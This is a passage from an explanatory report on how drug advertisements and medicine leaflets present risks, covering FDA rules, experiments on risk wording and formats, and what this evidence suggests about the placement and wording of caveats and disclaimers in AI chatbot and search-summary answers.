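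One critic of the Distraction Study objected that a statistically significant improvement may still be too small to matter. That is a fair objection, since a large experiment can detect a tiny effect. The critic also pointed out that an advertisement without matching text is not necessarily misleading. But the FDA did not need to show that such advertisements were misleading, because Congress had required the presentation to be clear as well as truthful.

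The failure to find harm from cheerful images is harder to interpret. Viewers may be able to take in a warning about stomach bleeding while watching a grandmother play with her grandchildren. The study may also have missed a small effect, or the images may have changed how worried people felt without changing what they understood. The FDA drew no conclusion about positive images from the study. It based the ban on interfering elements on other research, in which noise, loud music and rapid scene changes reduced understanding. That evidence supports quieter music, but not replacing cheerful images with grim ones.

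Adding a risk to the most eye-catching part of a message can have an unintended effect. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* (Sullivan et al., 2018) tested this with people who had acid reflux or high blood pressure. Each person saw one of five versions of a website for a fictitious drug for their condition. Every version gave the drug's benefits and risks in its text. One version had no video. The other four had either a patient's testimonial or a video explaining how the drug works, with or without some of the risks.

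People recognised more risks when the video mentioned them. But those who watched any video recognised fewer of the risks that appeared only in the text, and including risks in the video sometimes reduced this recognition further. Warnings on the front of medicine packs had a similar drawback. A designer who moves one risk into the video should check whether people still recognise the risks left in the text.

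The number of risks listed in an advertisement is a poor measure of its balance. Crystal Adams's 2016 audit of 68 online banner advertisements for prescription drugs found 1,307 statements of risk and 182 of benefit. But nearly 99% of the risks were in a scrolling section, while two-thirds of the benefits were in the main part of the banner. The main parts of the 68 banners therefore contained about 15 statements of risk and 121 of benefit in total, so anyone who didn't read the scrolling text would have seen mostly benefits.

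None of these studies shows that the rules prevent injuries. The experiments measured what people understood or recognised soon after watching an advertisement at the researchers' request, and Adams analysed the banners without testing readers. The experiments therefore cover the attention and comprehension stages of the warning model, but not motivation or behaviour. They also don't test people who are doing something else when the advertisement comes on. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that format can change how much people learn about a drug's risks even when the facts stay the same.

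### More letters since September 2025

On 9 September 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the health department to increase the risk information in drug advertisements and the FDA to enforce the existing rules. The same day, the administration announced more than 100 warning and cease-and-desist letters and thousands of letters telling companies to comply, and promised closer oversight of social media. *FDA cracks down on drugs ads, promises to end adequate provision ‘loophole’* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the FDA would also abolish the adequate provision option.

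By July 2026, Latham & Watkins had counted more than 40 "untitled letters" from the FDA's drug promotion office in 2025 and 2026, compared with five in 2024. These letters allege less serious violations than warning letters do. Many of the 2026 letters concern the overall message of an advertisement. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of this "net impression" and urges companies to balance claims of benefit with clear risks. A complete list of side effects may not protect a company if the rest of the advertisement contradicts it.

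Most of the letters seem to concern websites and other digital promotion. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 98% of 212 FDA letters were about digital channels, mostly brand websites. The figures come from VAB, a trade group for television and video companies, which has an interest in showing that television is not the problem. But they are consistent with the shift in spending toward digital advertising. In 2025, companies spent $18.7 billion on digital advertising, up 21%, and $6.9 billion on television, down 4%.

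The number of letters measures the FDA's enforcement effort, not whether patients understand advertisements better. Companies may respond with clearer warnings, but they may also add more small print to be safe or move their advertising spending to places the agency checks less often. Repeating the banner audit or the Distraction Study on advertisements from before and after September 2025 would help distinguish these responses.

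### The plan to end adequate provision

The largest change is still a plan. The government's July 2026 list of forthcoming regulations included an FDA proposal, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", with a target date of December 2026. The proposal would remove adequate provision, so a television or radio advertisement would have to contain the full brief summary. On 11 November, the law professor Zywicki (2026) described the rule as "still in the early stages" in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, and there was no news of its publication by 5 December.

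The publication date could slip. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that the agency's acting head, Kyle Diamantas, has resigned, effective 4 December, and that Sara Brenner will replace him. He had held the post only since May, when the previous commissioner resigned. According to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, the proposal is one of 43 that the FDA planned to issue in 2026. After publication, the public usually has 60 to 90 days to comment before the agency starts work on a final version. The previous advertising rule took 13 years to go from proposal to final text.

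The case for the change is that adequate provision separates the benefits from most of the risks. Everyone who watches the arthritis advertisement sees the grandmother dancing, but only people who visit the website can read the complete list of side effects. The health department calls this a "loophole" that has let companies "withhold vital safety information in advertisements". Companies also choose what to advertise and pay for the airtime, so it seems reasonable to make them disclose the risks to the same audience. According to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026), the administration says that the change "does not constitute a ban" and that complete safety information would help consumers make informed decisions.

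Opponents reply that nobody could afford to broadcast the resulting advertisements. A brief summary often fills several pages. Reading one of 1,500 words aloud at 150 words a minute would take ten minutes, while a typical drug advertisement lasts 30 to 60 seconds. The company would have to buy at least ten times as much airtime, nearly all of it to recite risks. Levy and Wasserstein say in *Coming Soon* (2026) that the rule could effectively ban broadcast drug advertisements by making them too long to afford. Zywicki notes that the FDA itself expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising".

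The second objection matters more for presentation format, because it would apply even if airtime were free. *Experts*, an article by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that specialists think many consumers would find the longer advertisements hard to understand. A viewer who hears "stomach bleeding" listed between rash and dry mouth in the fourth minute may not remember it. FDA researchers found signs that a shorter list of serious risks, with a note that there are others, could improve recall. Other evidence suggests that a long list can make a drug seem less risky.

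The plan would also fit poorly with the 2023 rule, which is meant to help viewers understand a selected set of risks. The new plan would give them every risk in a medium they can't skim. The FDA has not said whether broadcasters would have to use the same brief summary as magazines or could use a shorter one. A 90-second summary of the main risks might improve on the present major statement, but ten minutes of labelling probably would not. The effect on social media is also unclear.

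A rule that required ten minutes of risks to accompany 35 seconds of benefits would also be harder to defend against a constitutional challenge. When the FDA defended the 2023 rule, it stressed that companies kept control of most of the advertisement and that the on-screen text did not reduce understanding of the benefits. It could not easily say the same about the longer requirement. Its best defence would be that viewers need the whole list of risks to avoid being misled, but it has allowed advertisements without that list for nearly three decades.

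Some critics of drug advertising think better presentation cannot solve the problem. The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban direct-to-consumer advertising. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* says that neither new regulations nor stricter enforcement could sufficiently reduce the harm. If the main harm is that healthy people ask for drugs they don't need, even a perfectly clear list of side effects might prevent only part of it. But a ban would keep some viewers from learning useful information, such as that a treatment exists for a condition they have been putting up with.

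### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

The company selling the arthritis pill knows which risks to include in its major statement because the approved labelling lists them, including stomach bleeding. The FDA can check the advertisement against that labelling. The developer of the chatbot that told the man with toothache to take 6 grams of paracetamol has no equivalent list of the errors in its answer. If it knew the figure was wrong, it would correct it rather than put a warning under it.

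A drug company can know that its drug will cause stomach bleeding in some patients without knowing which ones. An AI developer could similarly test its model on thousands of questions about doses to find out how often it goes wrong, and in what ways. A warning could then name a likely kind of error instead of saying that AI can make mistakes. But a patient who knows about stomach bleeding can watch for the symptoms, whereas someone who knows that 2% of dose answers are wrong would still have to check the packet or ask a pharmacist to find out whether a particular answer is right.

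Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. The FDA justifies its rules partly by pointing out that companies have every reason to advertise a drug's benefits clearly and little business reason to do the same for its risks. A warning about stomach bleeding, for example, may cost the company a sale. An AI developer may also dislike warnings, because they can make its product look unreliable, but it earns nothing extra when the man takes 6 grams instead of 4, and it would usually prefer the answer to be right. It therefore has less reason than a drug company to hide a known danger, though it may still have reasons to make uncertain answers look more certain than they are.

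Some of the rules depend on features of television. A viewer cannot slow down the narrator, so matching on-screen text gives her a second chance to catch a risk. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can already reread it. Matching text would be more useful when a chatbot speaks its answers aloud, and the screen could show the dose and the caveat at the same time. The standard for audio might be adapted to written answers by requiring a caveat to be at least as easy to read as the claim it limits.

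Compliance would be harder to check for chatbots than for drug advertisements. The FDA estimates that companies will produce about 570 television drug advertisements a year and spend about five hours checking that each one meets the 2023 rule. Chatbots write a new answer to every question, so nobody could review each one in advance. Any similar duty for AI would have to apply to the design of the display or to a sample of answers.

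A missed warning may also do more damage in a chatbot's answer than in an advertisement. The viewer of the arthritis advertisement cannot get the pill without seeing a prescriber, who may know that she has had an ulcer. The man with toothache can buy paracetamol at a supermarket and take it that evening.

The comparison is closest when the danger comes from the drug rather than from an AI mistake. Suppose the chatbot gives the man the correct limit of 4 grams and recommends paracetamol for his tooth. The risk to his liver is printed on the packet and is as well known as the arthritis pill's risk to the stomach. The developer can't claim ignorance of it, and fair balance would be a sensible test of whether the answer presents the risk as clearly as the promised pain relief.

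## Tables, numbers and short lists of risks

A drug company can describe the same risk as a percentage, a word such as "rare", a row in a table or the ninth item in a list. All four can be accurate, but they give readers different ideas of the danger. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on drug information, and the more useful ones changed only how the facts were presented.

### The drug facts box

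Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, researchers at Dartmouth, developed the drug facts box because most drug advertisements did not say how well the drug worked. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements they examined gave any data on benefits. The box is a one-page table that lists good and bad outcomes. For each outcome, it gives the percentages of people who had it with the drug and without it.

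*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) uses the example of Abilify, which doctors sometimes add to an antidepressant that isn't working well enough. One of its side effects is akathisia, a severe inability to keep still. An advertisement for Abilify listed akathisia among the common side effects, between dizziness and anxiety. In the trials, 25% of patients had akathisia with the drug and 4% without it, a difference of 21 percentage points. The share of patients with a clinically important improvement was only 11 percentage points higher with the drug than with a placebo. A table showing both differences lets a reader see that Abilify gave akathisia to more people than it helped.

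The researchers published two randomized trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Among those whose advertisements included the box, 68% chose the objectively better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. In the second trial, Dartmouth Medicine reports, 72% of people with the box correctly identified a drug's benefit, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

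These differences are large, but the box changed the content as well as the format. People who saw the standard advertisements had no figures for the benefit, so they could only guess. Schwartz and Woloshin also declare a financial interest as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) put the same facts in a table and in prose. They asked 2,305 UK residents to read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people, then answer 12 questions with the information still in front of them. People given the table got 80% of the answers right, and people given the prose got 70%. The table helped people at every level of education.

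Six weeks later, the two groups answered 30% and 28% of the questions correctly from memory, so the table helped mainly while people could see it. Both groups had felt about equally well informed, but the people who read prose had understood less. People who misread a paragraph may therefore not realise they need to check it.

The table made no clear difference to decisions. In the table group, 63% would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% in the prose group. In the heartburn trial, one drug was better than the other, but here neither treatment was clearly right or wrong, so people who understood the facts better had no particular reason to change their minds.

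Tables may help mainly by making facts easier to find. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three European medicine leaflets in which people found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found. None of the 27 studies in the review directly showed that a better format reduced medication errors or injuries.

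### The FDA's tests of numbers

In 2010 Congress asked the FDA whether drug advertisements should include a standard summary of benefits and risks in numbers. The agency ran three experiments, which it describes in *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*.

In the first experiment, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw a drug advertisement and then answered questions without being able to look back at it. When a print advertisement gave the drug's success rate as both a frequency and a percentage, 42% could report how many people out of 100 the drug would help, compared with 3% when the advertisement gave no figures. Adding a bar chart or table to a frequency raised the share from 38% to just over 50%. On television, a bar chart raised it from 28% to 69%.

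In the second experiment, 5,068 people with heartburn could look back at the advertisement. Between 75% and 89% reported the figures correctly, depending on the question. Being able to look back is closer to reading a chatbot's answer, although the reader may act on the answer hours later.

More numbers did not always help. The third experiment compared advertisements that said how many patients improved with ones that also said how many did not. The second version made people worse at remembering how many patients had improved on a placebo.

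In the cholesterol experiment, people also generally thought the more effective version of the drug was less risky, although both versions had identical risks. If this happens with AI answers too, a chatbot that exaggerates a drug's benefit could make readers underestimate the drug's risks, even if it states them correctly.

The FDA decided not to require a standard box. It accepted that a box could work for a drug with one use and straightforward trial results, but many drugs have several uses or conflicting trials. That is a good reason not to impose one format on every drug, but the box can still be used where it fits. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which Woloshin co-wrote, still recommends presenting benefits and harms side by side.

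A chatbot could avoid part of the FDA's problem by making a table for one patient's question. But a clear table would make a wrong figure easier to find and understand. Participants in Brick and colleagues' study trusted the table and the prose about equally, so putting a wrong figure in a table may not make it more believable.

### What "common" and "rare" mean to readers

European medicine leaflets have long used a fixed set of words for the frequency of side effects. Readers usually take these words to mean much higher risks than the official definitions. Yang and colleagues report an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins, a type of cholesterol drug, estimated the chance of a side effect from either a word or a number:

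| Term | Official definition | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The average estimate for "rare" was at least 180 times the highest rate the word officially covers. Patients who saw the number were much closer but still overestimated the rare risk at least twentyfold.

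*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of ten trials. On average, people's estimates of the risk of a side effect were 35 percentage points higher when it was described as "common" than when they were given the number, and 10 points higher when it was described as "rare". People who saw numbers also said they were more likely to take the medicine. Vague words can therefore discourage people from taking a drug they need.

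Readers also interpret the same words differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that individual estimates for "rare" ranged from 0 to 80%, and those for "common" from 10% to 100%. According to the FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, a survey of 1,069 consumers and 1,080 primary care physicians found similarly wide variation in how respondents interpreted words such as "some" and "many".

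Redefining the words would probably not solve the problem. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants saw a frequency and chose a word for it. For a risk of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official term, "uncommon". So people may call a 0.5% risk "common" but imagine something far more frequent when they read the word in a leaflet.

Putting a word beside the number can bring back some of the exaggeration. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding words to numerical ranges raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly.

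When a chatbot describes liver damage as "rare", the actual risk may be 1 in 5,000 while the reader imagines nearly 1 in 5. Giving the rate is better if a reliable one exists. Such a rate comes from counting patients, unlike the confidence percentages an AI system might attach to its answers. If the chatbot has no reliable rate, a vague word is better than an invented number.

### One risk in three forms

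Numbers can mislead too. In 1995, news reports and letters to UK doctors said that a newer type of contraceptive pill increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. The increase was only 0.014 percentage points, from about 0.014% to 0.028%. Büchter and colleagues write that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

| Form | Calculation | What a patient might read |
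|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | (0.028 − 0.014) ÷ 0.014 = 100% | The new pill increases the risk of a clot by 100% |
| Absolute risk | 0.028% − 0.014% = 0.014 percentage points | The new pill increases the risk of a clot by 0.014 percentage points |
| Natural frequencies | 0.014% is about 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 7,000 women has a clot with the older pill, and about 2 in 7,000 with the new one |

The relative figure leaves out the starting point, so an increase from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 sounds as alarming as one from 1 in 7 to 2 in 7. The absolute figure gives the size of the increase but doesn't show that the risk doubled, and few people can picture 0.014%. Natural frequencies, which count people in groups of the same size, show both. The relative figure can still be useful to a woman who knows that her risk of clots is unusually high, because doubling it matters more to her.

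Relative figures can exaggerate benefits as well. Schwartz and Woloshin cite the advertising claim that Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The four-year risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, a drop of 1.3 percentage points. When an answer gives a benefit in relative terms and a side effect in absolute terms, the comparison can be unfair even if both numbers are correct.

The evidence does not clearly favour natural frequencies over percentages. Yang and colleagues cite two small experiments suggesting that some readers understand natural frequencies more accurately. But in a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages and frequencies together. Frequencies can also cause misunderstandings. Among Brick and colleagues' participants who left comments, about 8% mentioned the sample size, often because they thought "out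 of 100" was the number of patients in the study.

Wording can affect the symptoms people report. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Among people who read a standard description of the side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive description of the same risks.

### How minor side effects dilute serious ones

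Adding a side effect to a list ought to make a drug seem more dangerous, or at least no safer. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, found that adding minor side effects to serious ones made the side effects as a whole seem less severe. They ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. The table gives average ratings from five of them, on a scale from 1 to 7:

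| Drug and format | Serious side effects only | Serious and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, drug facts box | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol (fictitious), short description | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The two Cymbalta advertisements were the same except that one had an extra three seconds in which the narrator mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the longer version remembered more of the serious side effects but gave the drug a lower severity rating. Failing to notice the serious risks therefore cannot explain the lower rating.

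Sivanathan and Kakkar think people average the side effects instead of adding them up. Suppose a reader scores each of four serious side effects as 6 and each of two minor ones as 2. Adding the minor ones raises the total from 24 to 28 but lowers the average from 6 to about 4.7.

Averaging is arguably a sensible way to answer "How serious are this drug's side effects?" But in four of the experiments, people also rated the overall risk of using the drug, and these ratings fell too. That looks like a mistake, since headaches do not make liver damage any less likely.

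The effect is small, about 0.29 standard deviations across the combined experiments. Its consequences are less certain. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that lower severity ratings make a drug more attractive, but in at least three of the experiments, adding minor side effects made no detectable difference to how attractive people found the drug overall.

Emphasizing the serious side effects prevented dilution, although the drug facts box did not. When the description of Xylopinol showed them in larger, bold red type, the average rating was 5.84, almost the same as when the description left out the minor ones. A writer can therefore keep the full list and still show which items matter most.

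### Leaving risks out

Another option is to shorten the list. *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018) tested this for the FDA with television advertisements for drugs that treat depression, insomnia and high cholesterol, using 500 people with each condition. Some heard the usual list of risks, and others heard only the serious risks that a patient could do something about. Some versions also said that the list was incomplete.

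Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, gives the details:

| Condition | Risks in the full list | Risks in the short list | Effect of the short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17 | 8 | Better recall and recognition of the serious risks, and better recognition of benefits |
| Insomnia | 11 | 6 | Better recall and recognition of the serious risks, and better recognition of benefits |
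| High cholesterol | 6 | 4 | Better recall of the serious risks only |

The benefit was most limited for the cholesterol drug, whose full list had only six risks. Cutting it to four may not have saved viewers much effort.

People who heard the short list had no chance to learn the risks it left out, including nine for the depression drug. Only 63% to 70% of viewers (corrected for guessing) later recognised the notice that there were other risks, so about a third might have taken the short list for a complete one.

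Longer lists of risks sometimes have advantages in print. In a test of magazine advertisements described in the FDA's summary of its completed research, people spent more time on advertisements with longer risk sections and in some cases remembered more risks. But remembering more risks doesn't necessarily mean remembering the most serious ones.

According to Citeline's *Less Is More*, the FDA considered limiting the risks mentioned in television advertisements to those that are severe, serious or actionable. It now plans to require the full brief summary, which would do the opposite.

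### An AI answer with ten caveats

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot says that most adults can take it for a few days and adds ten caveats. Nine are minor, such as a reminder that it may upset the stomach, but one is a warning that ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin.

The drug experiments suggest that the nine minor caveats could make the whole list seem less serious. If she scored the warfarin caveat as 7 and each of the others as 2, the average would be only 2.5. This is an inference from advertisements, and the effect could be weaker in an AI answer because the warfarin caveat plainly applies to her, unlike a side effect that might happen to anyone who takes a drug. She may act on it whatever she thinks of the rest. Dilution would be more dangerous if she didn't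 know that her tablets were warfarin and relied on her general impression of how risky ibuprofen is.

The chatbot could show only the three most important caveats, but it might choose the wrong ones. Suppose 40% of readers would act on the warfarin caveat in a list of ten, and 70% in a list of three. If the chatbot left it out of the short list one time in ten, 63% would still act on it. With these invented figures, the short list would be better unless the chatbot omitted the caveat more than 43% of the time. Emphasising the warfarin caveat within the full list is safer in one respect, because the caveat is still there if the chatbot emphasises the wrong item.

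A test of such an answer should measure separately whether readers understand the warfarin caveat. Yang and colleagues describe a trial label for an over-the-counter contraceptive pill. The average score was high because at least 95% of people understood each of 10 of the label's 11 main points, but only 89% understood a warning that could prevent serious harm, which was meant for people who had previously had a blood clot.

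Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also ask the woman what other medicines she takes before it answers. If she mentions warfarin, it can advise her against ibuprofen, so she doesn't have to find the one caveat that applies to her.

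## Where the warning is placed

Google shows AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. In February 2026, The Guardian reported that overviews on medical questions showed no disclaimer until readers clicked "Show more" and went to the end of a longer text. There, in smaller and lighter type, Google advised them to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and added that "AI responses may include mistakes". The Irish Examiner also ran the article, under the title *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

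### Google's disclaimer and the errors above it

A month earlier, The Guardian had asked charities and medical experts to check some of these overviews. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* describes several mistakes they found. One overview contained advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

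Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful. In February it did not deny that the disclaimer was missing from the first view, but said that overviews often recommend seeking medical attention in the summary itself, when appropriate.

That reply has some force, because far more people will read a sentence in the summary than a notice at the end of a longer text. But "See a doctor if the pain continues" doesn't warn readers that the summary may be wrong, so it can appear next to a wrong dose without making anyone doubt the dose. It also appears only if the model includes it, and models have become less likely to add medical disclaimers unprompted.

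Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reported in January that two searches about the normal range for liver tests no longer produced an overview. By the time of the February report, Google had removed overviews for some medical searches but not all. Removing an overview removes both its errors and whatever it got right, but does nothing for the many searches that still produce one. In an analysis of 146 million results pages that Search Engine Journal cites, 44.1% of medical searches triggered an overview.

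A disclaimer behind a click can affect only the people who click. Suppose it comes at the end of a longer text, 20% of readers open that text, and half of them reach the end. Only 10% of readers then see the disclaimer. If readers would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, the disclaimer could reduce that to 72% at best, if everyone who saw it caught the error. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since people who open the longer text may already be more careful.

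Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, told The Guardian that a single summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading further. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer to come first, in type as large as the rest. More people would see it there, but it is less clear whether seeing it would change what they do.

### Five places for a warning

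A designer could put a warning about the paracetamol dose in any of five places:

| Position | Where the man with toothache would find it | Likely advantage | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Above the first line | He reads it before he believes the figure | He doesn't yet know what it refers to, and may skip it to get to the answer |
| Beside the claim | Directly under "6 grams" | He is already looking there, and can see what to check | The system has to choose the right claim |
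| After the answer | Below the last line | It can correct an impression he has just formed | He may stop reading, or take the tablets, before he gets there |
| Permanent footer | Under the box where he types his questions | It is on every screen and takes no space in the answer | He sees the same words every day and stops noticing them |
| Behind a click | Under "Show more" or "About this answer" | The answer stays short | He may never open it |

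Regulators also have to choose among these positions, and California already specifies where some AI notices to patients go. But most of the advantages and weaknesses in the table are guesses based on how people generally read. Experiments have compared only a few of the positions, mostly using messages other than AI disclaimers.

A warning's wording also tends to vary with its position. "Check this figure" makes sense only near the figure, while "AI can make mistakes" could go in any of the five places. If people make fewer mistakes with a product that puts specific caveats beside its claims than with one that has a general warning in the footer, the difference could come from the position, the wording or both.

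### Acting at once and remembering a week later

Two well-known experiments on timing seem to disagree. In the first, from 1987, Wogalter and colleagues gave people written instructions for a chemistry task, with a warning to wear protective equipment. More people put on the equipment when the warning came before the instructions than after them, probably because someone who carries out each step as she reads it will already have handled the chemicals by the time she reaches a warning at the end.

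A separate warning at the top is easy to miss. J. Paul Frantz studied how people use the labels on products such as drain cleaner, and found them "highly goal-directed". They scanned for the part of the label that helped them finish the job and filtered out the rest, much as many patients overlooked the pharmacy stickers. Guidelines on where to put warnings, he said in the University of Michigan's *Product warning labels*, assume that people are looking for safety information. His findings favour putting the warning within the instructions.

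The second experiment found an advantage for information that comes afterwards. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after they had given their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, all of them rated the same headlines again without tags. Across two versions of the experiment, with 2,683 participants in total, the tags changed the number of headlines that people misjudged as follows:

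| When the tag appeared | Misjudged headlines a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues attribute the result to memory. A tag that arrives after someone has made a judgement acts as feedback, and people remember feedback well, especially if it surprises them. A tag shown beforehand worked worst. It should have worked best if false beliefs persisted because people refused to give them up, since people would not yet have had a belief to give up. The researchers think that people store both the claim and the correction, and that the correction fades sooner.

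The advantage of showing the tag after the headline rather than with it came largely from the true headlines, so it is less relevant to AI errors than the table suggests. For false headlines, tags shown after the headline lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown with it by 0.08 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence against showing the tag first is stronger. Tags shown before the headline did not reduce belief in false headlines at all, and did significantly worse than tags in either other position.

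The two experiments measured different things, so both results can be correct. Wogalter and colleagues recorded what people did within minutes, when a late warning was useless. Brashier and colleagues recorded what people believed a week later, and nobody had to act on a headline in the meantime. They also put tags that came before or after a headline on a separate screen, where they were hard to miss. On a real page, position affects whether people see a warning as well as how long they remember it.

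If the man with toothache has the tablets in his hand, he has to see the warning before the figure or along with it. If he reads the answer at noon and takes the tablets at midnight, what he remembers matters more, and he might remember a warning longer if it comes at the end of the answer. A caveat beside the figure and a short reminder at the end could cover both cases, but neither experiment tested that combination, and the reminder would make the answer longer.

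A fact-checker's tag also differs from the warnings a chatbot can usually give, because it marks a claim as false instead of leaving the reader to check it. And the participants had just rated each headline, so the tag could correct a judgement they had already made. Brashier and colleagues expect a smaller benefit for people who scroll without thinking about accuracy. They also point out that if only some headlines carry a "false" tag, readers may assume the others are accurate. Similarly, caveats beside a few of a chatbot's claims could make readers think the rest had been checked.

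### Moving the answer instead of the warning

The best large experiment on position in AI search varied the position of the AI summary rather than that of a disclaimer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about health issues that the public disagrees on. The AI summary appeared at the top of the page, in the middle or not at all. When present, it emphasised either benefits or harms.

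People who saw a summary had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its point of view than people who saw none. Where the summary appeared mattered less. Attitudes were 0.10 standard deviations closer to a summary about benefits when it was at the top instead of in the middle, and 0.17 closer to one about harms. Only the second difference was statistically significant by itself. Placement had no clear effect on what people intended to do or on the policies they supported. The estimates for intentions were in the same direction (0.08 and 0.11), so the experiment may have missed a small effect.

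The result gives some support to critics of Google's design, because a wrong summary at the top of the page probably influences opinion a little more than the same summary lower down. A disclaimer may not gain the same advantage from being at the top. People who search for a health question read the summary because it seems to contain the answer they want. A disclaimer in the same place delays that answer, and Frantz's observations suggest that many people will skip it.

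### Disclaimers compared with no disclaimer

Most experiments on AI disclaimers compare a disclaimer in one fixed position with no disclaimer. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their first experiment, with 603 US adults, most participants read a one-sided article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. One group read the disclaimer after the article, and it had no significant effect on how far the article influenced their reasoning or on how much they trusted AI-generated information.

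Another group read a longer warning before the article. The warning explained why AI text can be biased or false. These people trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it influenced people who had no warning. In a second experiment, people read a correction of the article's content after the article, and this reduced its influence. The influence disappeared entirely only when people read both the general warning before the article and the correction after it.

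The messages differed in content as well as position, and content more likely explains these results. The longer warning was about AI in general, while the correction addressed what the article had said. Like the correction, the short disclaimer came after the article, but it had no effect, so these results don't show that warnings work better when placed last.

A prominent warning did no better with medical students. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 fourth-year students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases. The students then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

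The trial's result may not apply to other readers, because the students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, which left the warning little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.09 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Applied to the 15.3% rate, that interval runs from about 8% to 32%, so the warning might have halved the rate of changes or doubled it. And because the cases were ambiguous, a student who changed her mind had not necessarily made a mistake.

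The most encouraging result comes from *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a study by Bo, Kumar and colleagues in a Canadian university course on databases. In spring 2024, 199 students completed an assignment in which they answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with the help of a chatbot tutor. For half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder of its limitations, such as advice to verify the information for their specific problem.

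The tutor often gave poor explanations, and students' average scores fell after they used it. The drop was 0.05 out of 1 for students who saw the reminders and 0.14 for those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with the reminders also changed slightly fewer answers, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but chance could easily explain that. They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their problem more fully or questioned its replies.

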